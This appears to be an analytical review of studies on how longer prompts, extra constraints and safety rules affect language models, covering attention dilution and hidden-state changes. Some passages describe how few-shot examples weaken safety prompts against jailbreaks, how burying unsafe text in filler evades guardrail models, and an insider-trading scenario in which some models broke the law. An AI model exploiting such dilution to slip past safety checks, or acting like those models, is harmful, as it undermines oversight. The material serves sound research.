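In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs that three people owned. Under the constraints, its answer needed at least 18 sentences, a step-by-step method and clear headings, and could not use the word "metal". Claude correctly found that they had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

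Other failures look more like conflicts with the task. One programming problem specified a function's name, and a constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash put "close" in the specified function's name, so the name no longer matched the specification. It could have satisfied both requirements by putting the word in a variable name. The low programming scores may therefore partly reflect constraints that were compatible with the task but easy to satisfy in a way that broke the task's requirements.

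SUSTAINSCORE also doesn't penalise a model for ignoring the constraints. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B kept 95.8% of its correct maths answers, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model, kept 92.8%. But Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored only 52.8% on a separate test of following instructions, compared with 87.4% for the Qwen model. It may have kept more correct answers partly because it largely ignored the added text. A deployer who uses this measure should also report compliance with the constraints.

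### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

To check whether the extra length caused the losses, Qi and colleagues had a model paraphrase each maths problem to match the length of the version with constraints. The paraphrase was supposed to add no information or requirements. They call the resulting drop "negligible", but their figures show a larger effect.

| Model | Still solved after a longer paraphrase | Still solved with five constraints |
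|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% |

On average, the models lost 5.4% of their correct answers with the paraphrase and 10.6% with the constraints. About half of the measured loss therefore occurred without any constraints.

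Length may not have caused that half either. The researchers kept only problems that the model had solved once, so some were borderline problems that it would fail with a slightly different wording. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 problems, and solves each of the other 20 with half of all possible wordings. It solves about 90 with the original wording. With an equally good new wording, it again solves about 90, but only about 85 of those are problems it solved before. Its SUSTAINSCORE is 85/90, or 94%, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The researchers could have removed this effect by testing all the problems under both conditions, including those the model failed at first.

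The constraints still seem to do some harm of their own. All six models did worse with them than with the paraphrase, by 3 to 8 points. But this control covered only maths, where the losses were smallest. The much larger losses in programming have no length-matched comparison.

Some individual constraints do far more harm than average. Kutomanov's review cites a 2026 study in which adding a format requirement cut one model's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 93% to 27%.

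### The cost of the first few constraints

Qi and colleagues also varied the number of required keywords from 1 to 16 for eight models on maths problems. Most of the loss in problem solving came with the first five keywords, and adding more made little further difference. On average, the models satisfied more than 94% of the constraints but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved without them, so a test of compliance alone would have missed most of the damage.

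Their results for different types of constraint fit this pattern. Across all three kinds of task, the 15 smaller models kept an average of about 81% of their correct answers with one constraint and about 73% with five. The first constraint lowered the average by about 19 percentage points, and the other four together lowered it by only about eight more.

Part of this shape may come from how the researchers selected the problems. The first constraint changes the wording, which is enough to lose some borderline problems, but adding more constraints doesn't cause the same loss again. A comparison that started from several neutral rewordings would show a smaller initial drop.

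Qi and colleagues warn against excessive constraints, but the curve suggests that a deployer who cut 16 such constraints to 10 would gain little. It is uncertain whether this applies to safety instructions, because the constraints were in the user's message and affected every answer, whereas a rule about weapons has no bearing on a maths problem. The experiment didn't test whether irrelevant rules do any harm.

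Rearranging the text did not reliably help. Putting the constraints before the problem helped some models and hurt others. Telling the model to think first and then satisfy the constraints barely changed Qwen3-32B's score but reduced GLM-Z1-32B's from 89.9% to 77.9%.

### A reasoning instruction in a 60-line prompt

A useful instruction can also stop working when it becomes part of a larger prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested this with a single question, which was whether someone with a dirty car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In an earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never got this right without help, but an instruction to work through the situation, task, action and result (STAR) raised its accuracy to 85%.

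Jo then put the STAR instruction in the system prompt of InterviewMate, a product that coaches people for job interviews, and ran each version with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| System prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| About 10 lines, mainly STAR | 100 of 100 |
| InterviewMate's 60-line prompt, with one candidate profile | 0 of 20 |
| The same prompt with another profile | 6 of 20 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the experiment doesn't isolate its cause. The production prompt was longer, had many more rules and cast the model as a job candidate instead of a practical adviser. It also set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which left little room for four reasoning steps.

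Jo blames conflict, saying that rules such as "Lead with specifics" made the model give its conclusion before reasoning. One reply from a separate manual test supports this. In it, the model first recommended walking, then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. However, "Lead with specifics, not generalities" doesn't ask for the conclusion first. Jo also mentions a "Point first" rule, but it doesn't appear in the full prompt printed in the paper.

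Length is a less likely cause. Jo's review cites research in which reasoning began to get worse at about 3,000 tokens, and the printed prompt has only about 500 words before the product fills in the candidate's profile. The two profiles also gave different results with identical rules, so the content of the surrounding text mattered.

Deleting the rules Jo suspects, one at a time, from the long prompt would test the explanation directly, and padding the short prompt to the same length would test the alternative. Claude's extended thinking was off in Jo's settings, so the result might differ for a model that reasons before it replies. Even so, the failure is a good reason to test every important instruction inside the full prompt, because a safety rule that passes alone may also fail there.

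### One word limit at five prompt lengths

*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) found that medium-length prompts led to the most constraint violations. Nine models had to explain eight concepts, such as photosynthesis, in exactly 35 words. GPT-5.1 compressed each full prompt of about 135 words to four shorter lengths, the shortest about two words. Three models judged the answers. Average compliance was 8.12 out of 10 with two-word prompts, 6.54 at about 27 words and 8.03 with the full prompts. Compliance dipped at medium lengths in 70 of the 72 combinations of model and concept.

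Each compressed prompt differed in wording as well as length. A two-word prompt has no room to state a 35-word limit. Baxi's example is "F=ma", to which a model naturally responds with a short definition. That definition may meet the limit without the model following any instruction.

A further experiment suggests that conflict does the harm. Baxi kept the 27-word prompts and the word limit but removed language that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" and "helpful" answers. Compliance improved in 71 of 72 cases and was perfect in 57. If those results are right, the models broke the limit mainly because other wording in the prompt encouraged answers too long for the 35-word limit.

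The paper's inconsistencies make the size of the effect hard to trust. The models listed in the methods differ from those in the results of the second experiment. Average compliance for 27-word prompts is 6.54 out of 10 in one place, but the second experiment starts from scores between 0.08 and 0.29 out of 1. Baxi also describes a 24-word answer as nearly perfect, although the scoring rules give only 4 or 5 points out of 10 to an answer that far from 35 words. Since all the prompts were much shorter than most system prompts, Baxi's advice to avoid prompts of 20 to 35 words has little relevance to a list of safety rules.

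### When two rules conflict

A conflict between instructions can be hard to notice from the model's replies. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models, with up to 122 billion parameters, pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different styles for naming data fields. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. At most 2.9% of replies to conflicting pairs flagged the conflict or hedged.

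This matters when a deployer fixes a fault by adding a sentence to the end of the system prompt. If the new sentence contradicts an earlier one, these models would usually keep following the earlier one without warning. Editing the original sentence is safer than leaving both in place.

Telling a model which instructions take priority may help, but it isn't reliable. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models to follow the one with the lower number when two conflicted. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, 51% to 99% followed the right one. Larger models generally did better, and letting the Qwen models think before answering usually helped, by up to 26 points. The tests covered conflicts over tools, files and formats, so the results might differ for conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

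### Short and long safety prompts

Direct comparisons of short and long safety prompts are scarce, and the clearest one involves a robot. In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GR00T N1.5, a model that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot did household tasks in a simulated kitchen while a program checked for hazards such as unstable grasps and contact between raw food and clean dishes.

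| Prompt | Tasks completed | Attempts with at least one safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| With a safety prompt of about 100 words | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| With a safety prompt of more than 400 words | 6.9% | 65.1% |

The long prompt lowered task success by 37 points and violations by fewer than seven. Much of the reduction in violations may come from the robot doing less. With the long prompt, 34.9% of attempts had no violation, but only 6.9% succeeded, so at least four fifths of the violation-free attempts were failures. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot that stalls early can look safe because it never reaches the dangerous part of the task. Their measure of violations per opportunity adjusts for this, but they don't report it for the safety prompts.

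Both prompts cover the same eight hazards and put safety above success, but the long one adds many specific prohibitions and repeated advice to slow down or stop. Without a version padded with neutral text, the comparison can't separate the effect of those instructions from the effect of length. The model may also have had trouble with any text unlike the instructions in its training data. Huang and colleagues call the test exploratory, and it is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond.

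The comparisons with chat models don't separate length from content either. These include the comparison of 32-word and 275-word instructions for Gemma 3 1B and the tests of growing lists of engineering principles.

Aithos' blog post *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes a test that varied the length of the scenario rather than the length of the safety rules. Aithos wrote 200 versions of a published scenario that tempts a model to trade on inside information, ranging from much shorter than the original to much longer, and ran each version 100 times on each model. Llama 2 broke the law more often as the scenario got longer. Qwen 3 broke it in about 31% of runs with the original text but almost never with much shorter or longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the law.

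The post is weak evidence about length because it covers only one scenario, and the wording and structure changed along with the number of words. Aithos suspects that some newer models had seen the published text during training, but the test can't confirm that. The post does support trying several wordings of each harmful request, since a single wording could make a model look much safer or less safe than it is.

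### When a longer prompt helps

Extra text can improve results when it gives the model information it needs. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tests this benefit separately from the effect of length. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, four system prompts for tasks that require several rounds of tool use.

| System prompt | Average input length | Score |
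|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 tokens | 22.9 |
| Default, repeated | 452 tokens | 23.6 |
| Default with two added instructions | 302 tokens | 36.0 |
| Default with all the added instructions | 448 tokens | 37.5 |

Repeating the default prompt had no clear effect, given that scores could vary by up to three points between runs. Adding relevant instructions instead, at almost the same length, raised the score by about 14 points. Most of the gain came from the first two instructions, so the remaining text may not have been worth including. The researchers ran each version once and measured task success, not safety.

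For safety instructions, the best use of extra words is often to state when a rule applies. For example, instead of Google Cloud's blanket ban on "public safety", a retailer could ban discussion of policing and emergencies, allow questions about using its products safely, and explain that customers could get hurt without that information. The narrower ban and the exception let the model give useful safety advice, and the reason may help it handle cases the writer didn't foresee, such as a question about a recalled toy.

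The longer rule could still backfire. Gupta and Tanwisuth's clearer prompts made models refuse more on average, and attackers can use an exception as a pretext. The deployer can compare the longer rule with the short rule plus neutral text of the same length, using harmful requests, harmless requests near the boundary and ordinary tasks. If the longer rule does better, the improvement comes from the added conditions and reasons, and cutting them would remove it.

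## What happens to attention and internal computation as the prompt grows

Attention dilution is one possible reason why added instructions make a model behave worse. In this explanation, the added text lowers the share of attention that goes to the text that matters, and the lower share makes the answer worse. Part of the first step follows from the attention formula, but testing the second requires experiments.

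### How the weights are calculated

Each layer of a model contains many attention mechanisms, called heads. When the model is about to write a token, each head gives every token so far a score. It calculates the score from two lists of numbers, one for the current token and one for the token it is scoring. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

a_j = e^(s_j) / [e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)]

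Here s_j is the score of token j, a_j is its weight and n is the number of tokens. The weights share a denominator equal to the sum of their numerators, so they add up to one. Each new token adds a positive term to the denominator, so if the existing scores stay the same, every existing weight falls.

Suppose a user's request has 50 tokens and the system prompt is the only other text. If all the scores are equal, the request's attention share is 50/100 beside a system prompt of 50 tokens and 50/2,050 beside one of 2,000. But if the request's tokens score 4 higher, each gets e⁴, or about 54.6, times the weight of a system-prompt token. The share beside 2,000 tokens is then:

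(50 × 54.6) / (50 × 54.6 + 2,000) ≈ 58%

| Length of system prompt | Equal scores | Request scores 4 higher | Request scores 8 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 50% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 2,000 tokens | 2.4% | 58% | 99% |
| 6,000 tokens | 0.8% | 31% | 96% |

The length in the last row is roughly that of Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 5. Dilution is therefore possible, but its size depends on the scores the model has learned to give. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, a rise of 2.3 in the request's scores offsets a tenfold increase in the other text.

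Real scores are less uniform than this, because they differ between heads and change with every token the model writes. A rule about weapons might score low when the user asks for a recipe and high when the user asks how to sharpen a knife. Adding rules can also change the request's scores, because the numbers a model computes for each token depend on the text before it.

### Theoretical limits on a prompt's share

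Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proves an upper limit on the attention share of any part of the input. The title refers to black holes, which retain almost no information about the matter that formed them. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by Δ, no token's weight can exceed e^Δ/n, so a group of m tokens has at most this share:

attention share ≤ m × e^Δ / n

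The proof covers models that rescale each token's vector to a fixed length before computing the attention scores, as most current models do. This keeps the scores within fixed limits, so Δ can't grow without limit. As the text gets longer, the share of attention that goes to any fixed group of tokens therefore approaches zero.

However, the limit may have no practical effect at realistic lengths. In the example with a score gap of 4 and a 2,000-token system prompt, the limit is 50 × 54.6/2,050, or 133%, which rules nothing out. Xiang measured a median gap of 17 to 18 in some early layers of Pythia-160m, a very small research model. At a gap of 17, the limit for a 50-token request falls below 100% only when the input exceeds about 1.2 billion tokens.

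The paper's main theorem limits how slowly a prompt's effect on the model's hidden state can fade. When two different prompts are followed by the same text, the difference between the two hidden states after t tokens of that text eventually shrinks about as fast as 1/t or faster, apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the numbers entering the rescaling step never get too close to zero. Xiang checked this on the texts in the experiments but can't guarantee it for every text, and acknowledges that the theorem gives no useful prediction for trained models at the lengths tested.

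In the deeper layers of trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the measured difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7). With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to about a quarter. But the added text came after the prompt and was unrelated to it, so the test resembles a system prompt fading over a long conversation more than a long system prompt in front of a new request.

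### Dilution as an explanation for weaker safety prompts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, use dilution to explain why adding example conversations can weaken a safety prompt. If the instruction has L₀ tokens and the examples have L_F, they claim that the instruction's expected attention share falls in proportion to:

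L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

This is the equal-scores case from the table above. The proof keeps the instruction's part of the softmax formula fixed while the denominator grows, so the instruction's share of attention falls. It falls at this rate only if the examples' scores are similar to the instruction's.

They tested the idea by counting safe responses to jailbreaks with two safety prompts. The task prompt begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses", and the role prompt begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant". They predicted that examples would weaken the task prompt through dilution but strengthen the role prompt by making safe behaviour more probable. Under the softmax formula, however, added text dilutes a role as much as a task if the scores are the same.

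On the harmful requests in AdvBench, the reported averages match the prediction. Ordinary question-and-answer examples raised the share of safe responses by 2.0 points with the role prompt and lowered it by 6.6 points with the task prompt. Refusal examples changed it by +2.2 and −8.7 points, respectively. But the task averages include a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B-Think, and the role averages don't. When both cover the same five models, the role prompt's changes are only +0.1 and −0.9 points. Across all four datasets, both kinds of examples slightly lowered the average for both prompts.

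Length also explains the results for individual models poorly. With the task prompt, the same ordinary examples lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's safe responses by 21.2 points but raised Qwen3-8B's by 4.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger average loss with refusal examples to their greater length, but they print one example of each kind, and the refusal is shorter, at 22 words against 25. The examples clearly can weaken a safety prompt, but these tests don't show that dilution is the reason.

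### Attention measured in long inputs

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured attention directly, but in guardrail models, which label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe and don't answer the user. They placed unsafe passages in filler text from Wikipedia and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 15 guardrails, the share of unsafe inputs detected fell from 76% to 25%, while accuracy on safe inputs hardly changed.

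In six of these models, the researchers recorded attention from the last token before the verdict. As the input became 128 times as long, the filler's share of attention rose and the unsafe passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. Equal attention scores would probably have produced a much larger fall, although the researchers didn't use the same passages at every length.

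To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the input, instead of adding filler. Attention to unsafe text was then higher at 32,000 words than at 250. Detection still fell from 85% to 68%, but with filler it had fallen by 51 points. Dilution therefore seems to explain most of the damage, and length seems to cause the rest in other ways.

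The drop in detection at moderate lengths depended heavily on the model. At about 4,000 words, roughly the length of the published Claude prompt, WildGuard-7B detected 14% of unsafe inputs, down from 86% at 250 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's detection rate fell only from 84% to 81%.

A chat model with a long system prompt has an easier task in one respect, because special markers show where the user's request begins. The guardrails had to find an unsafe passage at an unknown point in unrelated text. The filler also contained no instructions, unlike a system prompt. The experiment shows that dilution can do serious harm, but not that twenty safety rules are enough to cause such harm.

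The result applies more directly to deployers who run a guardrail alongside the chat model. Where possible, they should give the guardrail short pieces of text, without the full system prompt. When Chen and colleagues split long inputs into chunks and checked each one, average performance across the six guardrails improved by 22%.

### Attention to constraints after reasoning

Text that the model writes can also take attention away from instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering requests with constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and compliance usually fell. On a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, Llama 3 8B's compliance was 75.2% without reasoning and 59.0% with it.

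To look for a cause, they defined "constraint attention" as the average weight on each token of the constraints:

constraint attention = (1/|C|) × Σ a_j, for every token j in C

C is the set of constraint tokens that GPT-4o identified in each request, and |C| is the number of those tokens. The researchers averaged the attention weights over all heads, then over the layers, and compared answers written with and without reasoning. Attention to the constraint tokens was usually lower after reasoning. The drop was larger, on average, for requests where reasoning had reduced compliance, especially in the early and middle layers. Most of the published evidence for this comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

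Dilution could explain the lower attention, since the reasoning adds text between the constraints and the answer. But if dilution were the main cause of the failures, longer reasoning should have led to worse compliance, and Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. In the failures they read, models often focused on planning the content and missed simple constraints, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length.

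Constraint attention is an average per token, so it can also mislead when the number of rules changes. Suppose 20 constraint tokens have an average weight of 0.4%, for a total share of 8%. If a deployer adds 80 more constraint tokens and the average falls to 0.2%, constraint attention halves, but the rules' total share rises to 20%. A researcher who wants to find out whether rules take attention from the request needs the request's total share.

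### How much a safety prompt changes the hidden states

Another way to study a prompt's effect is to compare the model's hidden states with and without it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) does this for 17 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, giving each model 100 general questions under 20 short system prompts and under none.

They compared the hidden states with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 when the tokens' hidden states have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both runs, and falls towards 0 as the patterns diverge. They counted a layer as altered if its average CKA was below 0.95. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

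| Type of prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject area | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

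The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. In the largest models, safety prompts also altered fewer layers than personas did, with 9.1% versus 81.5% in Llama 3.1 70B and 5.1% versus 33.0% in Qwen2.5-72B.

Length does not explain this order, because the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the personas 13.8. Among very short prompts, content matters more than a difference of a token or two. But the experiment can't show what 2,000 tokens of safety rules would do. Usama and Chang also report no significant correlation between length and the share of altered layers (0.40, p = 0.505). That p-value is consistent with a calculation from five data points, presumably one for each type of prompt. With so few points, the test could detect only an extremely strong relationship.

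They conclude that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them, and that this helps explain why jailbreaks work. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it used general questions and no jailbreaks. A persona has to change nearly every answer, but a rule against illegal advice shouldn't change the answer to a geography question. A deployer may want a safety prompt to have little effect on ordinary questions, and Dherin and colleagues' Safety Operator method penalises a prompt for changing the computation on harmless requests. A fairer test would compare persona and safety prompts on harmful requests, where the safety rule applies.

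A small change in the hidden states can also have a large effect on behaviour. Usama and Chang cite earlier research in which refusal depended on a single direction in the hidden state. Moving the hidden states along that direction could turn an answer into a refusal while leaving CKA close to 1.

CKA also measures how much the pattern changes, but not whether the model becomes more or less likely to refuse. Usama and Chang compared the safety prompts with "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." The layer-by-layer CKA scores for the two had an average correlation of 0.997, and they infer that both kinds of instruction use the same internal pathways. But two prompts could change each layer by the same amount and still push refusals in opposite directions.

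Their evidence that the altered layers affect behaviour is better. They replaced the hidden states of the five most altered layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than doing the same to the five least altered layers. They measured how much of each answer to coding requests looked like code and didn't test refusals, so the result concerns format more than safety.

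They also trained simple classifiers to identify the type of system prompt from the hidden states. In the 14 smaller models, accuracy was above 85% at every layer, so information about the prompt was available throughout the model even where CKA hardly changed.

### Why attention weights are weak evidence of influence

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee that a token affects the answer. Each attention head multiplies each token's value vector, which is a list of numbers, by the token's weight and adds up the results. A token with a weight of 0.40 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.04, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 contributes a vector of length 0.20.

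Trained models often give a lot of attention to the first token of the input, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Xiang found that in trained Pythia-160m, the first token and some punctuation dominated the attention to the prompt but carried no information specific to that prompt. The first token usually belongs to the system prompt or the markers around it, so counting it can make the system prompt's share of attention look far more important than it is.

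Information can also reach the answer indirectly. The user's request comes after the system prompt, so the request's hidden states can already contain information from the safety rules. An answer token that attends only to the request could still depend on those rules. Xiang calls this route "relay" and measured it separately from direct attention to the prompt. At the end of the measured text, relay accounted for roughly half of the prompt's remaining effect in most layers of trained Pythia-160m. The figure is approximate because the direct and relayed effects partly cancelled out.

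Averaging attention over all heads can hide the few heads that matter. In the guardrails that Chen and colleagues studied, 5% of the heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention to the unsafe passage. If those heads kept attending to the passage while the others attended to it less, the average would fall even though the model still had the information it needed.

Attention and correct behaviour can be strongly correlated without one causing the other. A confusing request, for example, might lower attention to a rule and, separately, make the model more likely to break it. In the guardrails, attention and detection still had a correlation of 0.56 after the researchers adjusted for input length. To show that attention causes the change in behaviour, a researcher has to alter the attention weights while keeping the text the same.

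### Raising attention on purpose

Chen and colleagues took the heads that focused most selectively on unsafe text and multiplied their attention to the unsafe passage by 2, 4 and 8. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads slightly lowered detection. This is good evidence that attention in the selected heads affects the verdict.

The change in attention recovered less than a third as much detection as removing the filler, which raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead of the unsafe passage lowered detection to 24.0%, so the benefit came from the content that remained, not just from the shorter input. The rest of the loss may involve other heads or effects of the filler unrelated to attention weights.

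Several methods use the same idea to make chat models follow instructions better. PASTA reduces attention to everything except a marked passage, in a chosen set of heads. InstABoost multiplies the attention to the instructions by a constant. SpotLight raises their attention only when it falls below a target share. After multiplying a passage's weights by M, the method rescales all the weights so that they again add up to one. A passage with share p then has this new share:

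M × p / (M × p + 1 − p)

With M = 10, a request with a share of 2.4% would rise to about 20%.

Xiang tested a boost that grows with the length of the text to offset dilution. The drawback is a rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. These are the results for Pythia-160m. A lower exponent means the prompt's effect fades more slowly.

| Boost | Exponent in the last measured layer | Rise in perplexity |
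|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – |
| Half strength, on the prompt | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| Full strength, on the prompt | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Full strength, on the start of the later text | 0.53 | 10.3% |

In the control (last row), boosting other text slowed the fading much less, so general disruption of the model can't explain the whole effect. Xiang also told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A half-strength boost raised the share of samples entirely in French from 31% to 94%.

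This shows that more attention can make a model follow an instruction better, but not that dilution caused the original failures. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text, and the model repeated the instruction in its answers less often. So the extra attention may compensate for a model that follows instructions poorly, whatever the length of the text.

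Increasing attention to the safety rules also reduces attention to the request, because the weights still add up to one. This might make the model refuse too often, which the French test can't detect. A deployer would need to measure over-refusal and task accuracy as well as compliance. These methods require access to the model's internal computation, so they don't work with most rented models.

### Testing dilution with safety rules

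None of these five studies measures how a user's request loses attention as a deployer adds safety rules to the system prompt. A researcher with an open-weight chat model could test this as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred ordinary tasks, and write system prompts with 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 safety rules that allow all the tasks. For each prompt with rules, write a version with neutral prose of the same length, as in the length-matched comparison described earlier.
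2. Place the same correct answer after each prompt and request, and record the attention from the answer to the request in every head. Leave out the first token of the input, and calculate the shares from the remaining weights.
3. Let the model write its own answers and measure task accuracy.
4. With the longest list of rules, raise the attention to the request to the level it had without rules, and measure accuracy again. As a control, apply the same boost to an equally long piece of the system prompt.

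Using the same answer in the second step ensures that differences in the model's wording don't affect the attention measurements. The researcher can then calculate the request's advantage in score from its share:

advantage = ln[(share / (1 − share)) × (other tokens / request tokens)]

For the 50-token request with a 58% share beside 2,000 other tokens, this gives 4, the gap assumed in the example. If the advantage stays at 4 as the rules are added, the share falls only because there is more text. If it drops to 3, the share beside 2,000 tokens is 33%, and the rules receive more attention per token than the original text did. Comparing the rules with neutral prose would show whether their content is responsible.

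The accuracy scores would then show whether the lost attention matters:

- If the request's share falls but accuracy doesn't, dilution is real but harmless at these lengths.
- If rules and prose reduce the share equally but only the rules reduce accuracy, the cause is something about the rules other than dilution.
- If accuracy falls and then recovers when the researcher restores attention to the request, dilution probably causes at least part of the loss. The control boost should not produce the same recovery.

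A researcher could also record a safety rule's share of attention during the test described earlier, which places the rule in longer and longer lists. This would show whether any drop in protection comes with a drop in attention.
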